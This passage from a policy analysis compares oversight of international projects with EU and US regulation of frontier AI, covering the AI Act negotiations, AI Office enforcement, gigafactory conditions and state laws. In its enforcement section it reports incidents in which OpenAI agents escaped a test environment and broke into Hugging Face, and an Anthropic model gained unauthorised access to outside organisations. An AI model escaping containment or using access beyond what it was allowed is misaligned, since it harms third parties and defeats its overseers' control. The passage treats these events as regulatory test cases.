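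Water quality was about 4% worse downstream of states that had taken control. Sigman estimated the damage to downstream states at $17 million a year. The effect is modest for a country with so many rivers, and states may have changed in other ways when they took over. But the pattern is what one would expect if officials care more about pollution that stays in their own state.

### How far banks and rivers inform AI

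The bank studies support outside supervision but not pooled ownership. Federal supervisors and the European Central Bank do not own the banks they examine or receive contracts from them. If member governments supervised a joint AI laboratory through its governing council, they would also want the laboratory to succeed. The evidence would apply better to a separate inspectorate.

Banks are also easier to judge than AI, because supervisors have decades of experience, standard accounts and enough past failures to learn which warning signs matter. AI evaluators cannot yet check their ratings against hundreds of past accidents, so a stricter evaluator might just overestimate risk more often. The euro area's loss of information could also be worse in AI, where a distant inspector might depend on the developer even to interpret the test results.

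In the river study, pollution flows downstream, so the upstream state clearly has too little reason to prevent it. A stolen model or a cyberattack could harm people anywhere, including in the host country, so the host would have more reason to prevent harm than the upstream state does. Its incentives would still be too weak if most of the victims lived elsewhere. Neither study shows how large this effect would be, because a 4% change in water quality has no equivalent for model theft.

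### Conditions for strict oversight

The table compares the three projects with what a single country would probably have had.

| Case | Who could inspect | Who could stop it | Main victims of a failure | Compared with a national project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER construction | French regulator | French regulator | Workers and neighbours in France | About as strong, because of the treaty |
| CERN radiation | French and Swiss authorities | CERN, in cooperation with its hosts | Workers and neighbours in both countries | Probably weaker |
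| LHC disaster scenarios | Reviewers chosen by CERN | CERN | Everyone | Similar in practice, with less role for courts |
| Urenco's secrets | Mainly the country where each person worked | The same country | Countries threatened by new nuclear weapons | Weaker |
| Urenco's exports | Three governments | Any one of them | Countries threatened by new nuclear weapons | Stronger |

ITER had the strictest outcome, and three conditions favoured it. ASN was outside the project and would gain no contracts from it. French law let ASN withhold permission, so ITER had to prove that the next step was safe. An accident would have hurt people in France, to whom ASN ultimately answered. Mutual suspicion between the members, which the theory suggested might produce strong checks, seems to have played little part. The members accepted an existing regulator and a nuclear safety law that France had passed in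 the same year as the treaty.

Urenco's exports show that oversight can be strict without all three conditions. The Dutch government was a part owner, and a Brazilian bomb would not have mainly endangered the Netherlands, but the government had a veto and its parliament was watching. This arrangement is less dependable, because another parliament might have preferred the contract, and any partner can use a veto to bargain over something else.

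A joint AI project could copy ITER's legal terms fairly easily. Its treaty could place the project under the host country's safety law, allow inspectors in despite the project's immunity, and set hold points before large training runs and any release of the weights. Those terms would be only as effective as the host's AI law and regulator, which in most countries are far newer than French nuclear supervision was. The regulator would also need to make decisions at hold points much faster than ASN, which had a year.

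The treaty could not make the harm from an accident fall mainly on the host country. A host that gained the jobs and tax revenue from an AI cluster, while most of the victims of an accident lived abroad, would have incentives closer to those of a lenient state bank supervisor than to ASN's. The other members would then need their own inspectors and the power to refuse permission at each hold point. To avoid losing local knowledge, these inspectors could work in mixed teams with the host's inspectors, as European Central Bank staff do with national supervisors. The people in those teams should not answer to the ministries that negotiate the project's contracts.

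## Industrial interests and AI oversight in Europe and the United States

The governments that want AI companies on their territory also write the rules those companies must follow. In November 2023, this dual role held up the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission had proposed in 2021 to regulate AI by use, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many purposes. Spain, which chaired the talks among governments, worked towards a compromise with light rules for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

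France, Germany and Italy objected in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's abilities, limits and security tests, and would follow codes of conduct. An AI governance body could check the cards. The EU would consider penalties only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the problem. The three governments also rejected the two tiers.

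Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December. Under it, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. At the time, probably one or two American models and no European ones met the computing threshold for these stricter rules.

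The three governments therefore lost on the two tiers and on sanctions, but the deal included some of what they wanted. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, and developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

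### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the question of motive

The joint paper mentions "European players" but names no company. The obvious candidates were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, then Europe's best-known developers of such models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and was one of its first shareholders. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the EU should regulate products instead of models. Three days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

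The companies had an interest, access to ministers and much the same position as their governments, but this does not show that the governments would have taken another position without them. Italy signed even though it had no developer of similar standing.

The objection to two tiers also does not fit easily with the theory that the governments were simply protecting their firms, because stricter rules for the largest providers would have fallen mainly on American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if those providers faced looser rules. The governments may also have expected Mistral to grow into the stricter tier. Either way, they were looking after European industry, but the evidence that they favoured particular firms is circumstantial.

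The firms' interests soon changed. A government that weakens a law for a young company may find that the company's business has changed by the time the law applies. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of Parliament asked whether the argument for a European champion had served an American company. Later that year Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models. Mistral eventually signed the code of practice, while Meta did not.

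### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
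3. It can order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of pursuing the case. The Commission's publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers to be used if needed. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

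National authorities supervise most other AI systems in their own countries, while the EU's data protection supervisor covers EU institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A national authority would normally supervise a hospital's diagnostic tool, even if the AI Office supervised the model inside it. The Commission proposed giving the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model.

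The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to both banks and armies, the Act still covers the model but not its military use. The AI Office could not oversee a pooled project that built AI systems only for its members' armed forces, so the project would need to set up oversight in its own treaty.

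Industry won a delay to another part of the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main duties. The EU has since postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which Mistral had also asked to pause. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

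### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

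Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), citing Euronews, the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), it was still assessing the answers on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month.

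The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. EU guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if it affects people's rights in the EU, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* explains. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux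 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, though a cautious company might do that without accepting that it had to. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little power at the stage when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

Enforcement may be too slow even if the Commission wins the argument. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that under draft rules from October, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A long limit stops a company from escaping a fine by delay. But a fine in 2031 would punish the release of a model that hardly anyone still used, so orders to change or withdraw a model matter more for safety.

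The AI Office also needs people who can test models. In April it had more than 125 staff for all its work and had struggled to hire, partly because of rigid pay scales. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above normal government rates. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people work on general-purpose models alone by 2030.

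### Conditions on public computing

The Commission is also helping to pay for the gigafactories where companies may train the models it supervises. As a customer, it could ask for more than the AI Act requires. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) and EuroHPC JU's tender set extra conditions, but these mainly protect Europe's control of the facilities.

| Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|
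| Foreign companies in a consortium | The EU can restrict or exclude them to protect its interests or security. Companies from countries with a cooperation agreement are normally exempt. |
| Operations | The operator's own qualified staff must run critical services inside the EU. It may not subcontract core technical work to companies outside the EU. |
| Users | The operator must screen everyone. Time bought by the EU goes to users in member states and associated countries. |
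| Sensitive work | Uses with possible military applications require stronger cybersecurity and physical protection. |
| Model safety | The project must comply with the AI Act. |

Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the governments that pay for the facility. The operator will need the body's approval before giving access to foreign users whose access raises security concerns, changing the facility's ownership in ways that affect public interests, or significantly changing its purpose. The body will monitor the types of users and can suggest better screening. It has no stated power to approve a training run or inspect a model. Its members also want the facility to succeed, so it resembles a project's governing council more than an outside inspectorate.

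Public compute therefore comes with security duties beyond general law, but no clear duty to make models safer. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and ethics. The tender's minimum requirements refer to the AI Act but add no test that a model must pass. Bidders can earn points for security and trustworthiness, and part of the computing time that governments buy will come with safety filters and auditing tools. These filters and tools help a ministry that uses a finished model, but they do not stop another customer from training a dangerous one.

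The gap is clearest for open models. The EU may give free computing time to projects that develop "open-frontier" models, as long as the projects make those models widely available. The regulation does not require an independent safety test before release, which cannot be undone. The AI Act's duties would still apply if such a model posed systemic risk.

Governments could close part of this gap with little effort through their contracts with the winning consortia, and they have the most leverage before they sign. The contracts could require the operator to tell the AI Office when one customer books enough computing to pass the threshold for systemic risk. The developer already has to notify the Commission, but a report from the operator would let the AI Office check whether it has done so.

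European companies have asked for a different kind of safeguard. In a March letter, EAIF, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, urged the EU to exclude consortia dominated by foreign cloud companies and to reserve capacity for European users. EAIF made no request about model safety in the letter, and its members would gain customers and cheaper computing if the EU accepted its proposals.

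### State and federal rules in the United States

American states passed frontier AI laws before Congress did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in 2023. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law based on disclosure. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

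| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and models above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, protect weights, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
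| Maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Neither state requires a licence before a company trains or releases a model. Their laws mostly require developers to say what they will do about catastrophic risks and then follow through on it.

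Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with rules he considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court to strike those laws down or Congress to override them.

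On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and the court may have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what its agents do during a test. European regulators face much the same question under a different law.

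Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
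- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced another bill in September, which provides for an AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that continued for a year could cost a company about $91 million, far more than under either state law but much less than the EU maximum for a very large company.

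### Do members protect their own firms?

California is a demanding test of this claim because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google is nearby. The state has one of the first frontier safety laws and is suing one of its best-known companies. If members always shielded their own firms, California should have had the weakest rules in the country.

But industry did influence California's law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, and the one he signed requires less of them. New York's bill also became weaker before it took effect. In Europe, France and Germany opposed binding rules when each had a promising AI developer, and companies later won a delay to the rules for high-risk uses. The record supports the narrower claim that home governments often soften or postpone rules for firms they value, without necessarily blocking them.

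AI oversight also depends heavily on which official decides. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, but California's attorney general, who brings the state's lawsuits, is elected separately. Italy's government at first wanted no sanctions for model developers. Yet Italy blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Its data protection authority, which is independent of ministers, made that decision. Blocking a foreign company's app did little harm to Italian industry, but the same authority had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023, when the government was seeking AI investment.

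The Commission's enforcement has not yet tested whether the AI Office treats all firms alike. Its best-known cases concern American companies, and European governments have less to lose from punishing them than from punishing Mistral. The AI Office's response to a serious incident at a European developer would be much better evidence.

### A second line of defence

The EU gave up most of its backup enforcement for general-purpose models when it put the AI Office in charge. It had good reason to centralise. Under the EU's privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads the case, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some national authorities of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. Central enforcement prevents developers from benefiting from a lenient host country, much as the euro area's central supervision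 reduced favours to large banks. But if the AI Office lacks staff or gives in to political pressure, no national authority can fine the developer in its place under the same rules.

The United States has the opposite arrangement. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, and the president has tried to weaken state ones, but California could still sue OpenAI. The company therefore faced legal risk even with a captured or inactive federal government. The federal government did issue an order against Anthropic in June, but the order was aimed at foreign users and set no general safety standard.

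A second regulator helps catch violations that the first misses, but it helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each regulator misses 40% of serious violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of serious violations get past both. That share rises to 25% if half of each regulator's misses come from a shared cause, such as a developer's misleading report.

AI regulators share a weakness because they all rely heavily on what developers tell them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the reliance on companies' own declarations for the most demanding duties and asks for the capacity to verify them. The Hugging Face case also shows the limits of having more than one regulator. The AI Office and California acted on different legal grounds, so one may succeed if the other fails, but both acted after the attack. A lawsuit may make the next developer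 more careful, but it can't detect a dangerous test while it is running.

Additional regulators help even less once a model has spread. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek, but people could still download the weights after Italy blocked the app. CEPS therefore wants legal duties for platforms that distribute model weights, and an AI Office that can itself test models for dangerous cyber abilities.

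### The case for one set of rules

AI companies argue that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty different laws would multiply their costs without a proportionate gain in safety. For example, a developer might have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face within 15 days in California, within 72 hours in New York once the state's law applies, and within five days under the EU's code of practice, in different forms and to different offices. The staff who prepare these reports are often the ones who should be investigating the incident. Companies also object that one large state can in effect make policy for the whole country.

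The cost of complying with many sets of rules matters most for smaller developers. If each additional set cost $5 million a year, fifty would cost $250 million. That would be 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $500 million.

Supporters of state laws can reply that this is not the present situation. Only two of the most important states have such frontier laws, the main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York deliberately brought its law closer to California's. If complying with each set of rules cost $5 million, the two together would cost the smallest of these companies at most 2% of its revenue. A developer can also follow the strictest reporting deadline everywhere, since it may report earlier than a state requires.

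The companies would have a better argument if states made conflicting demands, for example if one required developers to publish details of their safeguards and another required them to keep those details secret. Congress could prevent this with a common reporting form and shared definitions, while leaving states free to set higher standards. California's law already allows part of this by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. A federal law that only cancelled state rules would also remove the duplicate paperwork, but nobody could step in if the federal regulator failed to act.
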